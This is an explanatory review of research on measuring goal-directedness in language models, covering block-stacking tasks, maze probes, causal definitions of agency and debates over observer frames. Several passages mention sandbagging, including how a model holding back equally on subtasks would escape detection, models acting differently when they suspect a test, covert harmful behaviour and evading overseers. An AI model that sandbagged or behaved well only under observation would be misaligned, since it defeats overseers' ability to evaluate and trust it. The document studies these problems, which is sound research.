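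Unlike the earlier measures, GD gives different scores to two mice that behave identically, because it also uses a test of ability separate from the task. The accuracy of the scores therefore depends on how well that test measures ability.

### Estimating what a model could do

Everitt and colleagues test ability by splitting a task into parts. In their simplest task, the model has several blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model isn't given their heights. It can measure each block any number of times, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate subtask, the same model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record how far off the estimate is.

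They then simulate a model that measures as well in the large task as it did in the small one. Each of 10,000 rounds goes as follows:

1. Take the true block heights, and the height of the tower that the model built, from one of its actual runs.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from those the model made in the subtask, and add it to the true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest, and record their true combined height.
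4. Record the combined height of two blocks picked at random.

Averaging over the rounds gives the three quantities in the formula. With four blocks, the best tower averages 17 cm and a random one 15 cm. Suppose the simulation gives 16.8 cm for a model, and the model's own towers average 16.4 cm. Its GD is (16.4 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.78. Small differences in height change GD a lot because the whole scale is only 1.8 cm long.

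The simulation makes no errors in step 3, so if a model measures well but mixes up two blocks when choosing or stacking them, the score counts the lost points as a failure to use its abilities. The estimate of ability may also be too low, because the subtask records how carefully a model measures when it has nothing else to do, and the model might be able to measure more carefully. In one run of the subtask, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings. For an 8 cm block, averaging three readings leaves a typical error of 0.46 cm, while averaging sixteen would reduce it to 0.2 cm.

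### Four tasks with blocks

The researchers used four main tasks, each with three, four and five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest two-block tower from blocks of unknown height | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
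| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, 20% of actions went wrong at random, and the environment's replies had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Psychologists regard persistence despite such disturbances as a sign of goal-directedness in people.

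The simulations for the last three tasks are longer. For Cognitive Effort, the researchers first ask the model to list as many arrangements as it can. Four blocks can form two towers in seven ways, and Gemini 1.5 Pro found all seven in one run. The simulation draws as many random arrangements as the model listed, adds the model's typical errors to their heights and picks the one that seems best. It then moves as many blocks to the wrong tower as the model typically does when picking from a list. For Plan and Execute, it moves more blocks to allow for mistakes in building. Drawing the arrangements at random probably underestimates a model that thinks of promising ones first.

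Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three versions of Google's Gemini (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The smaller models occasionally failed to finish a run in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100, and the researchers left those runs out. They also tried models trained to reason at length before answering, but these often generated the environment's replies themselves instead of stopping to receive them.

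### What the models left unused

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest scores. The paper gives the scores only in a chart, with 95% confidence intervals. Thomas Kwa, commenting on the forum post *GDM paper*, puts the two leaders above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, without separating the tasks. Everitt and colleagues stress that most models don't fully use their abilities even on such modest tasks. They are less sure about the two leaders, which seem to fall somewhat short on Information Gathering and the Combined task but score too close to 1 to rule out full use of their abilities. Kwa instead concludes from the same chart that the test is nearly saturated and can't show whether later models are more goal-directed than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa is right about these four tasks, though harder ones could leave room for later models to score higher.

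The models most clearly left ability unused when measuring blocks. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In a run of the Combined task with five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several readings, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

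Taking fewer readings isn't always a mistake. In a run of Information Gathering with four blocks, the same model measured every block once, saw that two were probably the tallest, and measured only those two again, three more times each. It built the best possible tower. An ideal agent would save effort in the same way, because the task requires knowing which blocks are tallest, not exactly how tall each one is. The number of readings is therefore weaker evidence than the GD score, which drops only if the towers are worse, as they were for most models.

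GD also showed differences between models that a ranking by task success would not have shown. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on it because they built towers as well within the full task as they did when building was the only task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given arrangement in isolation but did no better than the others in the full task, so their GD was lower.

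The models came in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Some of this agreement was to be expected because all the tasks involve stacking blocks and three share the same planning problem. The researchers also ordered the models by their scores on Cognitive Effort, where several were fully goal-directed, and used the other tasks to break ties.

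Two further tests don't involve estimating ability. In one, the model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, but the tower falls down when it reaches a certain height, and the model can then start again or give up. The average height reached matched the GD ordering for the five non-Gemini models, but not for the three Gemini models. The other test counts how many readings a model takes in the height-estimation subtask, where each extra reading improves the estimate by less than the one before. Psychologists use similar tasks, with diminishing rewards for continued effort, to measure human motivation. The median number of readings also followed the GD ordering, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But a high count doesn't always show determination, because a weak language model sometimes gets stuck repeating the same output and could measure a block 50 times for that reason.

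### Encouragement and discouragement

If GD measures something like motivation, changing a model's motivation should change its GD. On Information Gathering, the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter, so there was no point in bothering. Encouragement raised performance and discouragement lowered it, mostly in tasks with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed well below the level the simulation predicted.

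Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found a similar imbalance with ten different prompts and a much wider range of tasks, including programming and creative writing. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Telling a model that a task was meaningless or futile reliably reduced its effort, the length of its answers and their quality, as judged by another language model. Promises of money, threats and appeals to purpose helped only in some cases.

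The futility prompt includes the advice that "there is no point in trying hard", which a model trained to follow instructions could treat as an instruction. The drop after discouragement would then show obedience to the prompt rather than a loss of drive.

Nahum and colleagues also asked the models to rate their motivation from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the overall quality of the work at between 0.33 and 0.41. But when models broke their ratings down, a factor for wanting to do the task (interest, value and challenge) correlated at 0.66 with a factor for being able to do it (mastery and lack of fear). A model that reports low motivation to count to a billion may be reporting that it can't do it. Self-reports therefore don't separate motivation from ability much better than behaviour does.

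### Later models

Developers have since replaced all eight of these models with far more capable ones, and nobody seems to have published GD scores for the new ones. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun. It compared each model's answers to several unrelated questions in one prompt with its answers to the same questions asked separately. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and several open models.

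GD's formula can be applied to their results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions. Accuracy on single questions is a proxy for full use of ability, and random guessing gets 25%.

| Model | Accuracy, one question at a time | Accuracy, six at a time | Score by GD's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.5% | 88.7% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 83.2% | 79.2% | 0.93 |
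| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 66.7% | 56.4% | 0.75 |
| R1 Qwen 7B | 49.1% | 23.6% | −0.06 |

Claude Opus 5's accuracy barely drops when it gets six questions at once. With ten, it drops by about 7 percentage points on questions that the model had answered correctly three times out of three. This is not just regression to the mean, because Li and colleagues used fresh runs to measure the model's accuracy on single questions. R1 Qwen 7B does slightly worse than guessing when it gets six questions at once, though it presumably has no goal of answering incorrectly.

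The mechanism resembles the one in the block tasks. Models reason less about each question as the number of questions grows, although nothing in the prompt limits them and most responses use under a quarter of the available space. Reasoning per question falls roughly as a power of the number of questions, with a median exponent of −0.54, so each of ten questions in one prompt gets about 29% as much reasoning as a question asked alone. Models then fail questions that need long reasoning but still answer easy ones correctly, because they had been reasoning about those for longer than necessary.

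Li and colleagues describe this as a badly managed budget and don't mention weak goals. A resource-rational agent with limited time would cut back more on easy questions than on hard ones, but these models cut back on all questions by about the same proportion. GD would count this as weak goal-directedness because the models fail to use their abilities well, but one could just as reasonably say that they lack the ability to manage effort. The score in the table can't show which description is right, because testing questions one at a time never requires a model to divide its effort among them.

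### Full effort on short tasks

GD avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's result by making the kind of assumptions they said were necessary. It takes the goal from the prompt and infers a model's ability from its performance on subtasks. This inference works only if models try harder on short subtasks than on long tasks, and ideally as hard as they can.

Everitt and colleagues think it plausible that models slacken less on subtasks than on the full task, and argue that their results support this. If models slackened just as much on subtasks, they would appear fully goal-directed, unless the length of the conversation made them worse. To check the effect of length, the researchers led the three Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the one for the full task. The models generally did better this way than when they did the full task directly.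 The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did worse in long conversations on the Combined task with four or five blocks.

This is good evidence that most models try harder on the subtasks, but it doesn't show that they try their hardest. A mouse with a perfect nose might be as careless in a smelling test as it is in the grid, in which case it would get 80% in both and have a GD of 1. Kwa suggests using the measure to detect sandbagging, deliberate underperformance on a test. That could work if a model held back only on the full task. If it held back equally on the subtasks, it would seem less able than it is and still have a GD of 1.

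### Tasks that split cleanly

The method also requires a task whose result researchers can calculate from the results of its parts. Kwa sees this as a serious limit, and few real jobs allow it. For example, nobody can calculate how good a piece of software should be from a programmer's scores on separate tests of reading, typing and debugging. Researchers may also be able to divide a task in more than one way. A model could use its abilities fully according to one division but not another, so a GD of 1 is never conclusive.

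A model must also understand how the parts of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, such as measuring the blocks before stacking them. The researchers had to add a hint to three of the tasks beforehand, saying that the first arrangement that comes to mind might not be the best. Without the hint, some of the models' poor planning would have counted as poor motivation.

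Combining skills can fail in less visible ways too. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) tests models on pairs of steps, such as naming the country a park is in and then that country's capital. Models sometimes get each step right separately but give the wrong capital when asked to go directly from the park to the capital. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, found that open models generally struggle to recognise which skills a combined task needs and to combine them, and that examples of the simple tasks can even make them perform worse. A lack of motivation is not a plausible explanation for getting a capital wrong. The block tasks are less affected by this problem because the model takes one step at a time and can reason before each, but a low GD on a harder task could easily come from the same weakness.

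### Goals outside the prompt

GD scores a model only on the goal in its instructions. Developers also train models to be helpful and honest, and may train them to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of these other goals. The Information Gathering prompt says that there is no limit on the number of measurements, but it doesn't say that the model can take as long as it likes.

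A system's GD can depend on whether its goal includes saving effort. Suppose the mouse whose nose is right 80% of the time sniffs once when it could sniff three times. Its expected utility is 0.6 out of a possible 0.79, so its GD for cheese is 0.76. If it also cares about the effort of sniffing, at 0.2 per sniff, its expected utility from one sniff is 0.4. That is the best it can do, so its GD for cheese and effort together is 1.

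Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people and animals also always weigh their explicit goals against others, such as saving energy. They argue that knowing how strongly a model pursues the goal it has been given is still useful. That seems right for anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a long job. This knowledge is less helpful for addressing the fear that motivates much of this research, that a system will pursue a goal nobody gave it. Such a system might neglect its instructions and get a low GD while working hard at something else. Kwa expects scheming to require a different kind of goal-directedness, more closely related to reasoning about means and ends, and stacking blocks hardly tests for that.

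## Checking the score under changed conditions and inside the model

GD, like the other measures, scores a system only on the situations it was tested in. MEG's value, for example, depends on which states the system visits. Suppose the cheese is always on the right during testing. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that wants to be on the right make exactly the same moves, so any measure based on those moves gives them the same score for cheese, however long we watch. Putting the cheese on the left could distinguish the two mice, and so might examining what happens inside their heads.

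### Changing what actions lead to

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

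The main example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. Suppose an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, or the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the way it chose only 25% of the time. Either change makes left the better choice, by 0.7 to 0.3, and a mouse that switches to left is responding to the consequences of its choice. The mouse needs many trials under the new conditions to learn about the change, so the experimenter looks at what it does after it has finished learning.

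A test like this can distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that just heads towards the smell, which the method of Orseau and colleagues could never do with ordinary data. If the experimenter crosses the passages, so that the one on the left comes out on the right, a mouse that wants cheese and can learn will start taking the opposite passage. If it still makes 20% errors, its score stays at 0.6, where 0 is random and 1 is optimal. A mouse that follows the smell enters the wrong passage 80% of the time, and its score drops to −0.6. A failure is harder to interpret than a pass, because a mouse that fails may want the cheese but be too slow to learn.

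Changing the environment can also distinguish a final goal from a means, which MEG can't do. A mouse may want cheese only to fill its stomach. Kenton and colleagues cut the link between the two. One could, for example, feed the mouse through a tube so that its stomach is full whatever it does. If the mouse has learned this and still changes its route when the cheese moves, it wants the cheese for its own sake. A further check is to make the mouse's choice affect nothing that follows. If the mouse was choosing for the consequences, it should then stop responding to where the cheese is.

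### The thermostat and its designers

By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its designers together count as an agent.

Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different policy if actions had led to different effects. The finished policy generally doesn't count, because it no longer learns. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

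This makes the verdict depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. A rock that a plumber chose to block a pipe would pass if the plumber counted as part of the system. When the system is a network together with its training process, it matters a great deal for safety which of the two adapts. If only the training process does, the network will keep doing what worked in training after conditions change, even when that no longer works. A network that adapts by itself could find new ways to reach the same result, including ways to evade its overseers.

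Language models are hard to classify by this test. Their weights are usually fixed during use, but their input can include new information about their situation. Kenton and colleagues point out that it is easy to tell a human that actions now have different effects. One can also tell a language model that "up" now moves it down. If it changes its moves accordingly, it passes the test without retraining, at least for changes that it can understand from text.

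Including a system's creation process can change its safety assessment. Everitt and others had proposed a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of the user's actual clicks. They argued from a causal diagram that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues consider how the model of the user was made. If its makers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the predictions, and so the recommendations. The system as a whole would then adapt to the way it influences people, which by this test is evidence that the influence is goal-directed.

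Kenton and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and goals in a system. Agents have to respond optimally to every change and break ties the same way each time. The experimenter has to be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. Separate agents also can't share a goal. If a human and a robot assistant have the same goal, the procedure merges them into one agent. The mouse with a 20% error rate violates the assumption of optimal responses, though a change in its habits would still be easy to see.

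The result also depends on which variables the observer includes. For example, an observer who leaves out the stomach will conclude that cheese is the final goal. The paper's examples are small diagrams that the researchers worked through by reasoning, so they don't show how the procedure would perform on a large trained network.

### What an observer can't predict

Running such experiments on a deployed system can be expensive or dangerous, so it would be useful to predict its behaviour in new conditions from old data. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove limits on this, even for an agent that is much easier to predict than a real one. They assume that:

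- the agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment
- it always takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model
- its model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer has watched it
- the observer can see the utility the agent receives, and has enough data to know what follows from each action.

In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original environment, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure level. Treatment B works for all of these patients, and A works for half. The system will now treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone to that level. It seems obvious that the system will choose B.

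But the patients who weren't at that level before may differ in other ways, and the data don't show how they would respond to A or B after taking the second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the original data. In one, B would work for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%. In the other, B would work for 40% and A for 80%. The system could have learned either model, and it would choose a different treatment in each case.

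For the 40% of patients already at the right level, the second drug changes nothing. B works for all of them and A for half, so they contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to B's advantage. For the other 60%, the system could believe anything from "only A works" to "only B works", which contributes between −0.6 and 0.6. The system may believe that B's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. An observer can rule out that the system will choose A only if the whole range is above zero, so the unaffected patients' contribution must be larger than the share of patients whose situation changes.

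Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this condition and show that no analysis of the same data could relax it. Data from additional environments can narrow the range if the agent's model is also correct in those environments. If the observer and the agent know only that something will change, but not how, the observer can't rule out any action, no matter how much data was collected before the change.

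Weaker assumptions about the agent make the range wider. The most relevant case for measuring goals is an agent that has learned a substitute for the utility that the observer sees. For example, the system might pursue its own idea of health instead of the test result that its makers measure. If the observer knows that at least 90% of patients with a good test result also count as healthy under the system's idea, the system's estimate of B's advantage could be as low as −0.64. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the estimate could be −1, the lowest possible value, and the old data don't help predict what the system will do. A high score for the measured goal therefore doesn't guarantee how the system will behave under new conditions unless the observer also knows how closely the system's own goal matches the measured one.

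These results describe the worst case. An action that the observer can't rule out may still be very unlikely, and the observer can often guess well by assuming that agents learn simple causal models. But that is an extra assumption, much like those that Armstrong and Mindermann said people need to infer goals. The observer can instead watch the system in the new conditions, for instance in a small trial with patients who take the second drug.

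Checking a score under changed conditions is difficult when the condition that matters is whether the system is in a test. A system with the goal of behaving well and one with the goal of behaving well only in tests do the same thing in every test they recognise. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, which adds to the problems described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures showing that this suspicion shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. That weakens any score based on behaviour in tests, because Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models show more covert harmful behaviour when researchers remove their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers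 add it.

### A language model in a maze

Arghal and colleagues both varied the test conditions and looked inside the model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, on square grids between 7 and 15 cells wide. The density of obstacles ranged from 0 (an open grid) to 1 (a maze without loops). For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, the model attempted ten grids, ten times each. It received an updated view of the grid before every move. The researchers had to set its reasoning effort to "low", because otherwise it didn't finish reasoning about the hardest grids even with 10,000 tokens.

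The share of optimal moves fell as the grids became larger and had more obstacles. In a later analysis with exact figures, it was 97.3% on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest, and it fell from 100% without obstacles to 66.6% in full mazes. Accuracy also fell steadily over the first 20 steps of distance from the goal and was erratic beyond that. Once grid size and obstacles were taken into account, distance had a significant effect only on the two largest sizes.

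The researchers also calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's policy and the optimal one. This measure compares each policy with the average of the two, and is 0 when they are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they have no actions in common. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a divergence of 0.11 from the optimal mouse, compared with 0.31 for a random mouse and 1 for a mouse that always runs away. For GPT-OSS-20B, divergence rose with size and obstacles, as expected from the fall in accuracy.

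Divergence is the less reliable of the two measures of goal-directedness. When several moves are equally good, the optimal policy in this study chooses among them at random. A system that never makes a mistake but always picks the same move from two equally good ones therefore has a divergence of 0.31, no better than the random mouse's. Such ties are common in open grids, where going up and then right is usually as short as going right and then up.

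Large grids also demand more skill, so neither trend shows that the model is less goal-directed on them. Arghal and colleagues also changed the grids in ways that should not affect difficulty. They mirrored each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, or transposed it (exchanged rows and columns). None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to accuracy or success across 300 pairs of grids. The researchers conclude that the model responds to what matters for the task and not to accidental features of the layout.

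That conclusion may be too strong, because the comparison tests for an average change in one direction. If all the trials of the mouse that always goes left were mirrored, it would lose the cheese in about half of them and gain it in the other half, so its average would stay the same. If the process that generated the grids favours no direction, the mirrored grids are another random sample, and even a strongly biased model would show no average change. Checking whether the model takes the mirrored route in the mirrored grid would be more informative.

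### The useless key

In one set of grids, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It reached the goal in all 100 runs, with 98.7% of its moves optimal. The researchers then removed the door, so the key was no longer needed. The model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

Those detours make up about 2% of all its moves, but they are unlikely to be chance, since at most about half of the possible moves in open space bring an agent closer to any given square. In another set of grids, the model could choose between two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

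Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions don't fully suppress this association. The prompt might also be the cause. It explains how keys and doors work and stresses that the key has to come first, so the model may have been trying to follow an instruction that didn't apply. Removing that passage from the prompt would test this. In either case, a model that pursues only the goal and one that also pursues keys would have behaved identically in all 300 grids of the main experiment.

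### Reading a map from the activations

A model may make a wrong move because it represents the positions of things incorrectly. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a model's activations. The probe received the coordinates of a cell and the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. From these, it predicted whether the cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid. Repeating this for every cell produces a map.

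A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of cells correctly, and 75.7% on grids 11 cells wide. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, identified 39.1% on those grids. The probe with a hidden layer found between 83% and 99% of goal squares and between 72% and 100% of agent squares, depending on grid size, but it also put these labels on neighbouring cells. It was worse at finding walls. When the researchers picked the most likely cell for the agent and for the goal, the guesses were less often exactly right on larger grids, but even on the largest they were less than two steps off on average.

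The probe's overall accuracy in decoding the map fell from 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterward. Another probe estimated the distance to the goal, and its average error fell from 3.2 steps to 2.7.

The researchers also tried to read the model's plan. They trained a decoder on 3,000 runs to predict up to ten upcoming moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from those after. Using the activations from before reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Those earlier activations also worked better than the later ones for plans of five moves or more. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the general layout and the longer route to the next step. They also checked whether the decoder might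 be solving the maze itself, in which case a larger decoder should have done better, but a four-layer decoder didn't consistently beat a two-layer one.

The evidence for long plans is weak. Routes often continue in the same direction, so a decoder that had learned only this pattern would predict five moves in a row better than random guessing. And after reasoning, the model has normally chosen its next move, so it isn't surprising that a decoder can predict it.

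### Wrong moves on a wrong map

Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would be optimal if the decoded map were accurate. They counted how many of the model's wrong moves were optimal on that map.

| Grids | Optimal on the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cells wide | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 cells wide | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
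| 11 cells wide | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 cells wide | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 cells wide | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Obstacle density 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Obstacle density 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| Obstacle density 1 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves fit the map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the model's failures come from a fuzzy picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If this is right, one could score a system against its beliefs instead of the truth, which would help solve the problem that GD addresses with separate tests of ability.

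The figure should be compared with chance. With few obstacles, two of the four moves are often optimal, so a move chosen without looking at the map would fit the map up to half the time. The 88.4% for grids with few obstacles is well above that, but the 37.4% for full mazes may be little better than chance. A good control would be to count how many wrong moves fit a map with errors of the same size in random places.

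The true grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does, with averages of 87% and 82.5% over the five grid sizes. If the model were acting on the decoded map, that map should be the better predictor. Most of the moves that don't fit the map are optimal on the true grid, from 86.6% of them on the smallest grids to 61.1% on the largest. The simplest explanation is that many of the map's errors come from the probe rather than the model.

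Arghal and colleagues' explanation is instead that choosing one cell each for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for each, the maps accounted for more of the model's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more candidates makes any move easier to fit. With ten possible positions for each, there are up to 100 combinations, and most moves will be right for at least one of them.

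### What a probe proves about use

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that the probe can extract, but the model might not use that information, or might get it from somewhere else. Here, the model can access the text of the grid whenever it chooses a move, so the blurry map at the end of the prompt could be a by-product.

To test whether a model uses information, one has to change the information and see whether the behaviour changes. Arghal and colleagues took pairs of small grids that the model solved correctly. The grids in each pair differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no optimal move in common. The researchers copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other, a technique called activation patching. Copying activations from a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, whether at the text of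 the grid or at the places where the probes had read their information. Copying all layers at once did change the move, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. When both grids called for the same move, patching left it unchanged in all 144 attempts, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

The success with all layers reveals little about the map, because replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is almost the same as showing it the other grid, and replacing everything just before the answer comes close to replacing the answer. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the relevant information is spread across layers, so that probes can read it in one place but narrow changes don't affect behaviour. This is possible, but the results are also consistent with the model not using the decoded map. They acknowledge that they haven't established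 a causal link.

Such links exist in other models. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues found that a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board that affected its predictions. The equivalent result here would be that the model walks to a different corner after researchers edit the decoded map to put the goal there.

Even that would mainly be evidence about the model's beliefs. The probe's label "goal" refers to the square marked G, and a model told to avoid G would need to know its position just as well. To test whether the activations also show what the model is trying to do, one could give it the same grids with the opposite instruction, look for a difference in the activations that predicts whether it walks toward or away from G, and check whether editing that difference reverses its direction.

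## Whether the score describes the system or the observer's model

Even an observer who can edit a model's activations has to decide what counts as the system, which goals to look for and what would count as pursuing them. Two papers from 2025 conclude that this rules out any objective measure. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, argues that a system has agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, only relative to a reference frame that the observer chooses. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a goal-directedness score measures how well a formal model fits a system, rather than a property of the system itself.

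### Four choices behind a verdict

Abel and colleagues start from a 2009 definition by Barandiaran and others. Under this definition, a system has agency if it has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and the four choices together make up the frame.

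The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example of the boundary problem. A person exploring a room with a stick can treat the stick as part of the body or part of the room. Similarly, a learning program may contain a random-number generator and a network with many layers, and an observer can draw the boundary around all of it or around only the last few layers. That choice can change which policy is optimal.

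Moving the boundary between agent and environment can change a score without any change in behaviour. Suppose the 80% mouse always goes where its nose points, but its nose points to the wrong side one time in five. If the nose is part of the mouse, the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, although it could get it every time. It is 0.6 of the way from random to optimal, and its MEG is 0.19. If the nose is part of the environment, the mouse receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, and no policy can do better than following it. The mouse then scores 1, with the maximum MEG of 0.69. This mouse also scored 1 on GD, because GD counts a poor nose as a limit on ability.

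Whether a system meets the second condition, being the source of its own actions, depends on which causes the observer includes. Abel and colleagues compare a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. In a model that leaves out the wrecking ball, the wall falls over by itself. Kenton and colleagues say that their own procedure for finding agents depends on the choice of variables, as Abel and colleagues point out.

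The trivial-utility problem affects the third condition. For example, a rock's behavior is perfect for the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. To exclude such goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or maximum entropy. Abel and colleagues count this principle as part of the frame.

Whether a system adapts also depends on how it is described. A mouse that turns left when the cheese is on the left, and right when it is on the right, changes its behaviour with the situation. But one could also say that the mouse applies a single fixed rule, and that only a change in the rule would count as adapting.

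*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) contains a more extreme example. It defines an agent as a function from past interactions to actions, and an environment as a function from past interactions to observations. Swapping actions and observations therefore turns any agent into an environment, and vice versa. By this definition, the grid that responds to each of the mouse's moves with a new smell could equally be the agent.

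Abel and colleagues argue philosophically and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work. Their argument does show that a verdict requires commitments. They also make the stronger claim that these commitments are arbitrary, but they don't establish it, because several boundaries can be reasonable without all possible boundaries being equally good.

People can also make mistakes after they have settled on a frame. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) separates whether there is a level of description with well-defined actions from whether different actions at that level lead to different outcomes. A system with only one possible action may seem active, but a test can show that it controls nothing. A test can also show when an observer has mistaken a timetable imposed from outside for the system's own choices.

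*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to letting an observer set a system's boundary. If an outside agent has to define where a system ends, something else has to define where that agent ends, and so on without limit. This regress is a problem for a theory of how agents come to exist, but less of one for measurement, which needs only an observer who already exists. The objection does suggest choosing the boundary that the system itself maintains, as an animal does. This is harder to apply to a language model, because the system could be its weights alone, or could include its instructions, its tools and the program that calls it.

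### Which cheese?

Rajcic and Søgaard's argument from granularity is about which goal to attribute. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now, or to claim it and eat it later. Adding a condition to any goal described by a list of conditions gives another goal, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just winning it. Rajcic and Søgaard think that telling such goals apart is very hard without precise definitions, and that precise definitions are impractical outside toy examples. They have the same doubt about a language model that seems to be blocking administrators' access to its weights.

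An experiment can settle some of these questions. Suppose the cheese is cheddar in half the trials and brie in the rest, and the mouse always gets the cheddar but gets the brie only 60% of the time. It gets the cheese in 80% of trials overall, so its MEG for cheese is 0.19. If utility may depend on the kind of cheese, the score rises to 0.36, because the more detailed goal predicts the mouse's behaviour better. If the mouse got each kind 80% of the time, the distinction would not raise the score and the observer could drop it. Extra detail can never lower the best score, though, so the observer should check the gain on new trials or penalise longer descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues and Kosoy do.

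An experiment like this can test only the details it varies, and some always remain untested. Arghal and colleagues cite a result by Amin and Singh (2016) that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer sees everything and can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built from language models.

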